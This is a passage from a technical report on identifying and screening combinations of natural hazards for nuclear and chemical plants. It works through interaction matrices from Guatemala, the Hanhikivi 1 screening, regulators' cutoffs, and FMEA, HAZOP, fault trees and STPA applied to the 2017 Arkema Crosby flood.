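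The experts on the project identified 577 correlations of both kinds. Decker and colleagues count 5,151 possible combinations, of which 82 are mutually exclusive, such as extreme heat and surface ice. Whether hazards exclude each other depends on the time scale, since a site can have both heat and ice in the same year. The other combinations can all occur by chance, so an assessor still has to cut the list down.

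The total of 5,151 is puzzling, because 97 hazards make only 97 × 96 / 2 = 4,656 pairs. A list of 102 entries would make 5,151 pairs, as would a list of 101 if each entry can also pair with itself. The project may have split some of the hazards for its chart, but Decker and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the total is right, the experts found a correlation for about 11% of the pairs.

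### Where the evidence comes from

Gill and Malamud filled in their global matrix from published research and other reports, and found interactions in 90 of the 441 cells, about a fifth. Gill's thesis gives the number of references as 209 and notes case studies for 74 of the interactions. The other 16 are weaker entries, and an assessor who copies the matrix should keep them separate. Gill and Malamud also divided the interactions into three levels, according to how well someone who knows about the first hazard can characterise the second. This is separate from whether the link exists, since scientists may be certain that earthquakes trigger landslides and still be unable to say which slope will fail.

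A mark in a global matrix means only that the interaction can happen somewhere. To find out which ones could happen in Guatemala, Gill and colleagues used five kinds of evidence. One was field visits, which took the lead author to volcanoes and Lake Atitlán over nine weeks. The yields of the other four were:

| Evidence | Amount | Interactions identified, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International literature | 169 sources | 32 |
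| Interviews with hazard and civil-protection professionals | 19 interviews | 28 |
| Workshop with civil-protection professionals | 16 participants | 13 |
| Government emergency bulletins | 267 bulletins | 9 |

The literature was the best single source, but it omitted 18 of the 50. The hazards listed also differed by source. Undersea landslides came only from the literature, and subsidence caused by movements of the Earth's crust came only from the interviews.

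Finding nine interactions in the bulletins took some effort. Gill and colleagues searched for six Spanish verbs that might connect two hazards, such as those for "cause", "generate" and "provoke". They read the text around the 143 results and found that 39 described one natural hazard affecting another. The low yield is not surprising, because the bulletins covered only about four months of 2010 and left out events in remote areas or with little impact.

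The national matrix has 50 interactions among 19 hazard types, and the matrix for the southern highlands has 114 among 33 subtypes. Interactions fill about a tenth of the cells in both matrices. Of the 50 national interactions, 15 only trigger the second hazard, 5 only raise its probability, and 30 can do either.

Gill and colleagues also made a second version of the national matrix that shows how many kinds of evidence support each interaction. Later assessors can use this simple record of the strength of the evidence to see where to look again. But the count can mislead if the sources are not independent. Interviewees who have all read the same report add little evidence beyond what it contains, as with the Japanese institutions that agreed about the trench earthquake.

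### How much the practitioners knew

The triggering links an assessor finds can depend on who is asked. At the workshop in Guatemala, sixteen civil-protection professionals each received a diagram of the 21 hazards and drew the links they thought could occur in the country. The number of links per person ranged from 8 to 35, with a median of 15. Together they proposed 86 different links, but all sixteen agreed on only two.

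Gill and colleagues compared these answers with the 50 interactions in the finished national matrix. The percentage of cells on which two matrices agree would be a poor measure, because most cells are empty. A participant who drew nothing at all would have agreed with the matrix on 391 of the 441 cells, or 89%. The team used Matthews' correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

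- TP (true positives) is the number of links that both the participants and the matrix include.
- TN (true negatives) is the number that both leave out.
- FP (false positives) is the number that only the participants include.
- FN (false negatives) is the number that only the matrix includes.

The result is 1 for complete agreement, about 0 for agreement no better than chance, and −1 for complete disagreement. For the links that at least three participants proposed, the counts were TP = 22, TN = 381, FP = 10 and FN = 28. The top of the fraction is then 22 × 381 − 10 × 28 = 8,102, the bottom is about 15,996, and the MCC is 0.51. The team also tried two other thresholds:

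| Participants who had to propose a link | Links on the group's list | Also in the matrix | In the matrix only | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 86 | 25 | 25 | 0.28 |
| At least 3 | 32 | 22 | 28 | 0.51 |
| At least 5 | 19 | 16 | 34 | 0.49 |

According to Gill's thesis, which used a slightly earlier matrix with 49 interactions, individual participants scored between 0.21 and 0.45. The group therefore did better than its best member, but only after the team discarded links that just one or two participants had suggested. With every suggestion included, the group scored 0.28, lower than some of its members.

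The threshold with the highest MCC may not be the best one for an assessor looking for omissions, because MCC weighs false links and missed links equally. A false link may take an hour to check, while a missed one may stay out of the assessment for good. Accepting every suggestion added 3 real links and 51 doubtful ones, which is probably worthwhile for a first draft.

The participants missed half of the 50 interactions. Some of these were rare, such as an asteroid impact causing a tsunami. The design of the exercise also explains part of the gap, because participants drew triggering links, while in 5 of the 50 interactions one hazard only makes another more likely. Gill and colleagues did not expect anyone to draw every link in a three-hour workshop. The comparison also favours the participants, because the workshop was one of the sources for the matrix. The workshop contributed 13 interactions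 to the matrix, fewer than the 25 in the comparison, probably because the team counted only links that at least half of the participants had proposed, the same threshold it used to choose the hazards.

The practitioners relied mostly on experience and their colleagues. Of the 21 people interviewed, 5 had access to research journals or used them regularly. When Gill returned to Guatemala with a draft in 2018, some participants doubted that landslides could cause tsunamis there. Several such interactions seem far-fetched until someone gives an example, and participants reported changing their minds after discussing the evidence.

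### What a table of pairs leaves out

Two hazards may together cause a third that neither would cause alone. At the Santiaguito volcano in Guatemala, eruptions leave loose ash on the slopes, and heavy rain then turns it into a lahar, a fast flow of mud and volcanic debris that can flood the rivers below. The matrix has one mark for ash making a lahar more likely and another for rain triggering one, but the marks don't show whether the lahar needs both or either is enough. Someone deciding when to evacuate a village mainly needs to know this, because rain that may be harmless on a slope without fresh ash may be dangerous a month after an eruption.

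Checking every group of three hazards the same way is impractical for a long list, since ASAMPSA_E's 97 hazards make 147,440 such groups. An assessor could instead look at each column with two or more marks and ask whether any of those triggers would be worse in combination. This would pick out ash and rain. It would still miss Pacaya and Storm Agatha, where the ash made the flood worse by blocking the city's drains. Gill and colleagues leave such coincidences for future work, but an assessor could record this one by adding "blocked drains" to the list.

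ASAMPSA_E took its list of hazards from earlier lists and its 577 correlations from expert opinion. Expert opinion is limited because people mostly remember what has already happened or what they have read about. A matrix built this way is useful because it combines the knowledge of many specialists, and a flood expert may know little about volcanoes. However, it will contain few links that are new to all of them.

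A general list such as the global matrix may also lack a trigger that local people know well. Several of the Guatemalan interviewees' examples appeared in no other source, including flooding on the Pacific coast when a high tide coincides with a build-up of river sediment. Local links between hazards can also change within a few years. A new road cut into a hillside can make landslides more likely in heavy rain, so a matrix that was accurate before the road opened needs to be reviewed afterwards.

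## Screening the combinations without discarding the dangerous ones

An interaction matrix produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Even a list of 22 hazards makes 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three. Each combination that stays in the assessment may need its own frequency estimate, event tree, and study of which walls and pumps would fail. Assessors therefore have to screen some out, but they risk dropping a hazard because it does little harm alone, before considering what it could set off or make worse.

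### The usual criteria and how they fail

Nuclear assessors mostly use five criteria to screen hazards: how often the hazard occurs, how far away it is, how much time there is to respond, whether a worse hazard already covers it, and whether it affects the plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey of national practice, *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers Canadian rules that contain all five. In *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same five for Japan.

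An assessor who screens by frequency drops anything rarer than a cutoff, such as once in 10 million years. But the frequencies of rare events are very uncertain, and the Nuclear Energy Agency found that almost none of the guidance it reviewed took this into account. Suppose nine out of ten experts estimate that a landslide reaches a site once in 100 million years, and the tenth estimates once in a million years. The median frequency is once in 100 million years, but the tenth expert's estimate raises the mean to about once in 9 million years. At the cutoff above, the assessor would drop the landslide if they used the median but keep it if they used the mean.

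Distance is a good reason to drop a hazard that can only happen in a fixed place, such as a tsunami when the site is far inland, an example given by the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA, 2020). But it is a mistake to consider only whether the hazard can reach the plant. A fire at a distant factory may never reach the reactor, but WENRA points out that a long evacuation of the surrounding area could still affect how the plant operates. TEPCO made a similar mistake when it set aside earthquakes on the trench as too far away to shake Fukushima Daiichi badly. The Canadian standard recommends that assessors who drop a hazard because of a plant's surroundings walk round the site to confirm the decision.

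Some hazards develop slowly enough for people to deal with them. Workers can clear heavy snow from a roof, for example, if they can reach the site and have nothing more urgent to do. An earthquake in the same week could make both assumptions false.

An assessor may also drop a hazard because the plant is already protected against a worse one. Canadian guidance gives the example of a small aircraft crash, which the plant's tornado protection may cover. A building that can withstand a tornado may well withstand the impact of a small aircraft, but a tornado does not bring burning fuel. WENRA lists fuel fires among the hazards that an aircraft crash can cause, so the assessor would have to consider the fire separately.

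Finally, assessors may screen out a hazard if it has no effect on the plant that could lead to an accident. Ordinary rain and spring tides easily meet this criterion, but WENRA wants assessors to keep them because they are so frequent that they may well coincide with an extreme of another hazard. For example, a storm surge that would stay below a sea wall on most days could go over it at a spring tide.

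Assessors apply similar criteria to combinations, and commonly drop one if it is no worse than the most severe hazard in it. This can discard a dangerous combination when a plant relies on different equipment for different hazards. *External Hazards* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, mentions a system with one component that can withstand earthquakes and another that can withstand floods. Either hazard alone leaves one component working, but an earthquake followed by a flood could disable both.

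### The Hanhikivi 1 study

Helander (2017), in *Identification and Analysis of External Event Combinations for Hanhikivi 1 PRA*, screened the combinations for a nuclear plant that the Finnish company Fennovoima was designing for the coast of the Bothnian Bay. The list had 22 single events, mostly to do with the weather and the sea. The screening went as follows:

1. Set aside earthquakes and geomagnetic currents, which come from solar activity, as independent of everything else. This removes 41 of the 231 pairs.
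2. Drop pairs that belong to different seasons, such as extreme heat and extreme cold.
3. Drop pairs that need opposite conditions, such as extreme heat, which needs dry weather, and heavy rain.
4. Drop pairs with such similar effects that the second event adds nothing, unless the two together are much worse than one.
5. Look for a link between the remaining events, either a shared cause or a way for one to cause or worsen the other. Drop the pair if there is none.
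6. Estimate how often each linked pair occurs, and drop it if the answer is less than 1 in 100 million a year. The cutoff is 1 in a billion where the pair would almost certainly damage the core.

Thirty pairs remained after the fifth step and ten after the sixth. Helander then looked for a third event linked to both events in a remaining pair, and found three groups of three. Each group combines strong wind and snow with algae, sea ice, or frazil ice (ice crystals that form in open water and can block an intake). Strong wind is also in eight of the ten pairs. The paper's conclusion gives 14 pairs and 5 groups of three because it counts two wind speeds separately.

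Building the groups of three only from surviving pairs saves a lot of work. It would also be safe if there were a single cutoff, since three events can't coincide more often than two of them do. But the cutoff is lower for combinations that are almost certain to damage the core, so this method can miss some of them. Suppose a pair occurs 8 times in a billion years and would probably not damage the core, so the assessor drops it. If a third event accompanies the pair half the time and makes damage almost certain, the group of three occurs 4 times in a billion years. That is four times the cutoff that applies to the group, but the assessor will never examine it because the pair was dropped.

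### Wind and algae

The most frequent pair at Hanhikivi was strong wind and algae. A storm can tear vegetation from the seabed and drive it into the intake that supplies the plant's cooling water. Helander estimated the frequency from four numbers:

- A gust above 30 metres a second has a probability of 0.03 a year.
- About half of the strongest winds come when the sea is free of ice: 0.5.
- About 60% blow from a direction that would carry algae towards the plant: 0.6.
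- Large amounts then collect near the intake half the time: 0.5.

The result is 0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0045 a year, or about once in 220 years. (The paper's results table has 0.0047, a difference that doesn't matter here.) The last factor is a deliberately pessimistic judgement, but it hardly affects the screening decision, because the estimate would have to be 450,000 times too high for the pair to fall below the cutoff.

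Experience at other plants on the same coast gives a rough check on the estimate. The probability of heavy algae there is 0.0105 a year, with or without a storm, so the estimate implies that about 43% of heavy algae events come with a gust above 30 metres a second. This is plausible, since heavy algae and strong gusts are both most common in late autumn.

The figure would be very different if wind and algae were independent. Helander does not give durations, so assume for illustration that each event lasts one day. The two would overlap if one began less than a day before or after the other, a window of 2 days in 365:

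0.03 × 0.0105 × 2/365 = 0.0000017 a year, or about once in 580,000 years.

The link between the events makes the combination about 2,600 times as frequent. The ratio depends on the assumed durations, but it would still be about 650 if the algae stayed for a week.

A stronger storm is rarer and more dangerous. Gusts above 39 metres a second exceed the local grid's design wind speed and have a probability of 0.0002 a year. By the same calculation, a storm that cuts off grid power and also brings heavy algae to the intake has a probability of 0.00003 a year, or once in about 33,000 years. An assessor who treated the grid and the seawater supply as separate protections would miss that one storm can threaten both.

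The calculation for independent events also shows a weakness in the fifth step. Helander dropped pairs with no link without calculating their frequency, reasoning that two rare, independent events would hardly ever coincide. Yet wind and algae would overlap by chance at about 170 times the general cutoff frequency. Two equally frequent one-day events fall below the cutoff only if each occurs less than once in about 740 years. Many of the overlaps above the cutoff would do the plant no harm, but an assessor would have to show that separately.

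Under an example set of criteria in the UK guide, an assessor can drop a combination of independent events only if the probability of them occurring together is also low.

### Why earthquakes cannot be set aside

Helander treated earthquakes as independent because they come from a release of energy in the Earth's crust, which events at the surface or in the atmosphere do not affect. Even if this were always true, it would only explain why other hazards don't trigger earthquakes. In an interaction matrix, it would justify leaving the earthquake column empty, where the triggers of earthquakes are recorded, but not the earthquake row, where the hazards they trigger are recorded. WENRA lists landslides, industrial fires and liquefaction, in which shaken wet soil behaves like a liquid, as hazards that an earthquake can cause.

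The column may not be completely empty either, because people can set off earthquakes by injecting water underground.

The study's fifth step, which is meant to identify cases in which one event causes or worsens another, would have caught the problem, but earthquakes never reached that step. Two other events on the Hanhikivi list, oil spills and wildfires, could plausibly follow an earthquake that cracked a storage tank or brought down a power line. The omission may matter little in Finland, where strong earthquakes are rare, but an assessor who used the same rule in Japan would drop the combination of earthquake and tsunami.

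An earthquake can also matter in combination with a hazard that it did not cause. The shaking may last for less than a minute, but ONR advises inspectors to count how long the effects last, including the time needed for repairs. Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a site once in 10,000 years, and a severe rainstorm comes independently once in 10 years. The frequency of an earthquake with such a storm soon afterwards depends on how long the damage lasts:

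- If repairs take one day: 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/365, or once in 36.5 million years.
- If repairs take 30 days: 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 30/365, or once in about 1.2 million years.

An assessor using a cutoff of 1 in 10 million a year would drop the combination in the first case and keep it in the second, although the cases differ only in how quickly people can repair the roof.

### The Japanese proposal of 2026

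In July 2026, Choi and colleagues at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency proposed a procedure that could become standard for Japanese nuclear plants. It has four stages:

| Stage | What the assessors do |
| --- | --- |
| Prescreening | Use judgement, experience and the five criteria to drop combinations that clearly do not matter |
| Hazard screening | Compare frequencies, assuming that every occurrence damages the core |
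| Fragility screening | Examine how buildings and equipment would behave, including any that an earlier hazard has already weakened |
| System screening | Examine how the whole plant and its operators would respond, including delays to repairs |

The assumption in the second stage is deliberately harsh. Assessors have not yet studied the equipment, and the assumption prevents them from dropping a combination because they expect the equipment to cope.

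The proposal also has assessors consider each hazard twice during prescreening, once alone and once in combination. For example, a road accident near the site might release a toxic chemical. The release may not threaten the reactor by itself, so the assessors could drop it as a single hazard. Choi and colleagues keep it for the combinations because it could hinder the operators or stop people reaching the site during another hazard.

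Their preliminary list has 25 hazards, including some that may matter only in combination. It includes heavy snowfall, although the team also uses snow as an example of a hazard that people have time to deal with. It also includes earthquakes and geomagnetic storms, which the Finnish study left out of its combinations.

To reduce the work, the team put the 25 hazards into 16 groups, which cut the number of pairs from 300 to 120. Grouping can hide a trigger when both hazards are in the same group. One group contains both tsunamis and the undersea landslides that can cause them, so a matrix of groups has no cell for this link unless the assessors also pair the group with itself.

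The frequency criterion is another possible weakness. It applies to hazards whose frequency is hard to calculate but below the plant's target for core damage, such as a direct meteorite hit. Assessors must therefore judge that the frequency is low without being able to calculate it well. This is reasonable for meteorites, but TEPCO could have made the same argument about the disputed trench earthquake. WENRA is stricter, and accepts rarity as a reason to exclude a hazard only if the assessor can show with a high degree of confidence that it is extremely unlikely.

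Choi and colleagues give a worked example only for prescreening, and they have not yet decided how a result from a later stage should lead assessors to reopen an earlier one. It is too soon to know whether their proposed procedure would catch combinations that existing assessments miss.

### How small omissions add up

Assessors apply a cutoff to each combination separately, so it does not limit the total frequency of the combinations they drop. If they drop 1,000 combinations that each fall just under 1 in 100 million a year, the total is nearly 1 in 100,000 a year. The true addition to the risk would usually be much smaller, because most of the dropped combinations would be far below the cutoff and many would not damage the core. But assessors cannot tell how much smaller unless they have kept a record of the combinations they dropped.

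At Hanhikivi, the 20 pairs dropped at the sixth step have a combined frequency of at most 1 in 5 million a year, so the cutoff itself did little harm. The larger uncertainty comes from the 201 pairs dropped earlier without a frequency estimate. Some of those are physically impossible, such as extreme heat together with extreme cold, but others are only unlinked hazards that could still coincide.

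Dividing a hazard too finely causes the same problem. Suppose landslides reach a site once in 20 million years. That frequency is five times the Hanhikivi cutoff, so the assessor should keep them. If the assessor divides them into ten equally frequent size classes, each class occurs once in 200 million years and falls below the cutoff. The assessment then omits landslides entirely, even though their total frequency hasn't changed.

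One remedy is to estimate an upper limit on the frequency of each dropped combination and keep a running total of these limits. The assessor can also work backward from an acceptable total. If the omissions together may add no more than 1 in a million a year, and there are 1,000 candidates, a cutoff of 1 in a billion a year is low enough even if the assessor drops them all. The total will be too high where combinations overlap, for example if it includes both "wind and snow" and "wind, snow and algae". An overestimate is acceptable here because if even that is small, the omissions can safely stay out.

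### What regulators ask for

Published cutoffs for dropping a hazard vary widely. Apart from the British one, which comes from ONR, those below come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2019 survey, so some may have changed since:

| Country or project | What has to be rare | Cutoff, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (engineering societies' standard) | Core damage from the hazard | 1 in a million |
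| Canada (existing reactors) | A large radioactive release from the hazard | 1 in 10 million |
| ASAMPSA_E | Fuel damage from the hazard | 1 in 10 million, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower |
| United Kingdom | The hazard itself, if it is a discrete event such as an aircraft crash | 1 in 10 million |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage from the hazard | 1 in a billion |

An assessor in the United States could drop a hazard that causes core damage almost 1,000 times as often as one that a Swiss assessor would have to keep. The other rows are harder to compare, because a cutoff on how often a hazard occurs is stricter than the same cutoff on how often it causes core damage. A hazard may occur many times without damaging the core. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many of the documents give no reason for the number they use.

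ASAMPSA_E's 1% rule ties the cutoff to the particular plant's risk, which is sensible for a new reactor with a very low total. It does not prevent omissions from adding up, since 100 of them at 1% each would equal the entire calculated risk.

Germany generally has no screening criteria of this kind. Its rules set out how to treat particular hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes. An assessor there can't drop an earthquake for being too rare, but rules for single hazards give little help with combinations.

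The British and European regulators agree that an assessor looking for combinations should not rely on the results of screening hazards one at a time. ONR wants the search to start from the unscreened list, except for hazards that missed the screening criteria by a wide margin in either frequency or consequences. The exception is reasonable for frequency but riskier for consequences. The Japanese team's chemical release, for example, might do no damage to the reactor, and so fall under the exception, but still stop the operators from doing their work.

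WENRA likewise warns against excluding hazards that could threaten the plant in combination, and says that meeting a general cutoff is not enough to justify dropping a hazard. It also asks assessors to include chance combinations of fairly frequent hazards, but considers combining two independent rare ones unreasonable. By the earlier arithmetic, leaving out pairs of rare hazards is safe for short events but less safe when the damage from one lasts for months.

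Neither regulator has a complete method for groups of three or more. ONR suggests using systematic expert judgement to add groups such as rain, wind and lightning to a matrix of pairs. It also acknowledges there is no international consensus on how to screen combinations, and considers it reasonable for now to use much the same approach as for single hazards.

The Canadian standard requires assessors to justify each decision to exclude a hazard. A written reason lets others check later whether it still holds. For example, if an assessor excluded heavy snow because the night shift can clear the roof, a manager who plans to cut the night shift can see from the record that the decision needs another look.

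## Tracing triggers through the design and operation of a system

Screening leaves an assessor with a shorter list of hazards and combinations, such as a flood together with a power cut. To find out what these would do to a particular plant, the assessor must trace them through its pumps, cables, valves and procedures. Engineers have several methods for doing this, and each answers a different question. The 2017 flood at a chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, is a good case for comparing four of them because it cut off the main power supply and also disabled most of the backup power equipment.

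### The flood at Crosby

The plant belonged to the chemical company Arkema and made organic peroxides, which other manufacturers use to make plastics. These chemicals decompose slowly and give off heat. Above a temperature that differs between products, the heat builds up faster than it can escape, and the chemical may catch fire. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its investigation as *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018). At the time of the flood, seven cold warehouses held about 367,000 pounds (166 tonnes) of peroxides that needed refrigeration. The least stable could start to overheat in this way at 23 °F (−5 °C).

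Arkema had several ways to keep them cold:

- Each warehouse had at least two electric refrigeration systems, one of them a backup.
- Two diesel generators could supply the warehouses if the main power failed.
- Liquid nitrogen from a tank could cool any of the warehouses without electricity.
- Workers could move the chemicals into refrigerated trailers, which ran on their own diesel for more than a week.

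Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 39 inches (about 1 m) of rain on the site in a few days. By the night of Sunday 27 August, rising water had forced workers to switch off six of the seven warehouses and move their contents into trailers. At about 2 am on Monday the water reached the main transformers. The generators started automatically, but the workers soon had to turn them off for their own safety. The nitrogen piping was under water too. Then the forklifts and trucks began to fail, so the crew moved the about 2,160 remaining containers by hand.

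Six of the nine loaded trailers stood on high ground. Water got into the fuel tanks of the other three, and those trailers burned on 31 August and 1 September. Emergency crews deliberately burned the remaining six on 3 September because nobody could safely check what was happening inside. Twenty-one people sought medical attention, and more than 200 residents could not go home for a week.

Arkema had analysed the hazards of these warehouses in November 2013. A team of five used the Structured What-If method, which works through a list of "what if" questions. They considered a compressor failure, a refrigerant leak and a loss of power, and rated the loss of power as an intolerable risk without safeguards. They then credited the safeguards with four levels of risk reduction: two for the generators, one for the nitrogen and one for moving the chemicals. This made the risk tolerable, so they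 recommended no changes. Their report did not mention flooding. Arkema's corporate policy already named floods as a possible starting event, but the company did not require every team to consider them until 2014.

### How can this part fail?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system and works up to the whole:

1. List the parts and what each one has to do.
2. List the ways each part can fail, called its failure modes. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak.
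3. Follow the effect of each failure on the equipment around it, and then on the whole plant.
4. Record the possible causes, how anyone would notice the failure, and which safeguards remain.
5. Rank the failures and decide which ones need action.

A few rows of an FMEA for Crosby might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Possible causes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrigeration compressor | Stops | Worn bearing | Second refrigeration system |
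| Main transformer | Supplies no power | Lightning, flood | Generators |
| Generator | Does not run | Flat battery, flood | Liquid nitrogen |
| Nitrogen valve | Workers cannot open it | Corrosion, flood | Refrigerated trailers |
| Trailer refrigeration unit | Stops | Blocked fuel line, flood | Another trailer |

Every row ends with a working safeguard because analysts using FMEA normally consider one failure at a time. "Flood" appears in four of the five rows, but the procedure has no step for comparing them. In a few minutes, the analyst can sort the finished table by cause and look for any cause listed for both a part and its backup. This helps only if someone listed "flood" as a cause, and a team that thinks of a generator as a machine may list only mechanical faults.

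FMEA is better at finding a small part whose failure has large effects, but it can also miss equipment that nobody thinks of as part of the system. An FMEA of the cooling system at Crosby might well have left out the forklifts because they were not refrigeration equipment, even though the last safeguard depended on them.

### What if the flow is more, less or reversed?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with a departure from what the designers intended. A team divides the plant into sections, usually along its pipes, and writes down what should happen in each. It then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For each combination that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. Unlike FMEA, a HAZOP doesn't need to start from a failed component, so it can also cover cases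 such as too much flow, which may come from a working pump with the wrong setting.

At Crosby, a team might have written:

- No electricity to a warehouse: a fault on the grid, a failed transformer or a flood.
- More heat in a warehouse: a refrigerant leak, an open door or a warm delivery.
- Less nitrogen: another part of the plant has used some of the tank.
- Reverse flow in the storm drains: water backs up from the ditch onto the site.

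Studying the drains would have been the most direct way to identify the flood risk. Engineers from Arkema's insurer reported in 2016 that the ditch beside the plant was a flood hazard. But a team studying refrigeration would have had little reason to include the drains in its study. Under "no electricity", the team would have considered the same loss of power as Arkema's own team and listed the same backups. The guide words apply to the process, and a team can work through all of them without asking whether the backups share a weakness.

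### What could defeat all the backups?

A PSA uses fault trees to break down the failure of a safety system, but a fault tree can also start from an outcome such as peroxides getting too warm. The analyst works backward from the outcome to events whose probability someone can estimate. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events that are each enough on their own. The analyst then uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the outcome.

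For Crosby, the main AND gate would have four inputs:

- the main power supply fails;
- the generators fail;
- the nitrogen system fails;
- the trailers fail.

If the fault tree contains only separate breakdowns, every cut set contains at least four failures, and the system looks very safe. Adding "flood" under each of the four inputs reduces the smallest cut set to a single event, because one flood satisfies all four.

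Common-cause analysis looks for such events deliberately. At every AND gate, the analyst asks what could make all the inputs happen together, and checks what they share: a room, a fuel supply, a design, a maintenance crew, a piece of software. For floods, the most useful thing to compare is height. CSB gives enough figures to do this for Crosby:

- The nitrogen valves and connections might be under water at an elevation of 52 ft, the level of a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year.
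- The generators stood above 52 ft but flooded during Harvey, when the water reached about 54.5 ft.
- The high ground was at 52 ft and the trailers' fuel tanks were 3 ft 5 in above it, at about 55.4 ft.

The trailers on high ground therefore had almost a foot to spare. CSB states that all the layers of protection failed, but also thinks the refrigeration on these six trailers was probably still working. The three that lost cooling were parked too low. A careful fault tree would separate the two groups, because moving a trailer uphill is much cheaper than raising a warehouse.

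### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a tank has two cooling pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail depends on how many of the failures have a shared cause:

- If all failures are independent: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands.
- If 5% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both: 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000509, or once in about 20,000 demands.

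The pumps now fail together about 50 times as often. Analysts call the 5% the beta factor, β. If each pump fails with probability p, both fail with probability βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Shared causes account for 98% of the joint failures in this example, so a third identical pump would achieve very little if the same causes disabled it too. The estimated rate of joint failure would stay at about once in 20,000 demands, although a calculation that assumed independence would give once in a billion. Giving the two pumps less in common would help more. If moving one of them to another floor cut the shared failures from 5% to 1%, both would fail about once in 91,000 demands.

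A beta factor is an average drawn mostly from pump or generator failures on ordinary days, so it can badly mislead an analyst about a rare event such as a flood. During a deep flood, nearly all the failures may share a cause. The analyst should therefore include the flood as a separate event in the tree.

The figures below are illustrative, but they show how much this could matter at Crosby. Suppose the main power fails three times in ten years, and each of the four levels of credit in Arkema's analysis makes a loss of cooling ten times less likely, as is usual for credits of this kind. Suppose also that a flood disables the main power and all the backups once in 2,000 years. The two routes contribute:

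- Ordinary power cuts: 0.3 × 1/10,000 = 0.00003 a year, or once in about 33,000 years.
- The flood: 1/2,000 = 0.0005 a year.

The flood would cause a loss of cooling about 17 times as often as all the ordinary power cuts combined. The frequency of such a flood is uncertain, but any flood that disabled everything more than once in 33,000 years would cause a loss of cooling more often than the power cuts the team analysed.

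The question most likely to have exposed the shared flood risk is therefore "What could defeat all the backups?" Arkema's manual came close to requiring it. The manual did not allow a team to take credit for a safeguard that the initiating event could disable, and CSB concludes that none of the safeguards would have qualified in a flood like Harvey's. However, the team's initiating event was "loss of power", and a diesel generator passes that test because it does not need the main supply. It fails only if the team also asks why the power was lost.

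The team would also have needed to know how high the water could rise. Long-serving employees remembered no more than about two feet of water, and one generator's base stood about two feet above the ground. They considered Tropical Storm Allison in 2001 the worst case, but the highest two-day rainfall recorded nearby was 2.7 inches for Allison and 23 inches for a storm in 1994. The federal flood map had placed the whole site in a floodplain since 2007. The insurer discussed its 2016 findings with the plant manager, who retired early the next year, and the interim successor did not know about the report.

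Even with the right map, the team might have protected the equipment only to 52 ft. A civil engineering standard for new buildings would have required 54 ft, still slightly too low for Harvey. Asking the question would have shown the team that the backups shared a weakness, but it might not have prevented the fires.

### Which instruction would be unsafe, and why might someone give it?

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at decisions as well as equipment. Its developers treat accidents as the result of inadequate control, and a controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Thomas (2020), one of those developers, includes flawed assumptions, human confusion and missing design requirements among the causes that STPA can help to find. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give practical guidance for people starting out with the method, and Rismani,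 Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt it to AI systems. It has four stages:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as injuries to neighbours, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" in a special sense, for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Peroxides without dependable cooling would be one.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back.
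3. For each instruction, ask whether it would be unsafe if it were absent, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
4. For each unsafe case, ask why it might happen.

In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Falzone and Sloss divide the possible reasons into four groups. The controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong feedback or none, the instruction may never arrive, or the equipment may not respond as it should.

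One important instruction at Crosby was to move the peroxides into trailers on high ground. It could be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem with the instruction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Absent | The peroxides stay in a warehouse without power |
| Wrong | The crew parks the trailers where water can reach the fuel tanks |
| Too late | Water has already stopped the forklifts and trucks |
| Stopped too soon | Some of the trailers never reach high ground |

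The crew began early enough to save all but the last three trailers. The delay had much to do with feedback. The twelve people who had stayed at the plant to ride out the storm kept expecting the water to stop rising. Even with half of the warehouses off, they did not believe they would lose another. They could see the water, but employees apparently did not know about the flood map, and the emergency plan did not mention that a flood could stop the refrigeration. The maximum rainfall forecast for the area also rose from 30 inches on Thursday to 50 on Sunday.

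An STPA team would turn this into a requirement, for example that the crew must have all the trailers loaded and on high ground before the water is deep enough to stop a forklift. Someone would then have to choose the forecast or water level at which the crew begins. CSB similarly suggests a high place on the site where trailers could stand ready before a hurricane. An FMEA would probably not lead to this requirement, because every forklift still worked when the crew needed to start.

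Another example is Highway 90, which ran past the plant and through the evacuation zone. Officials kept the eastbound side open for hurricane relief, but closed it when police officers reported driving through white smoke. Two firefighters then checked the plant and saw no smoke, and the road reopened. Soon afterwards, more officers drove into the smoke. The road had reopened too soon, largely because the feedback was poor. The sensors measured the temperature of the air in the trailers but not of the chemicals, and three of the nine trailers sent no readings. CSB accepts that the decision was difficult but thinks officials should have closed the road after the first report. A control structure that ended at the plant fence would have left out these decisions about the road.

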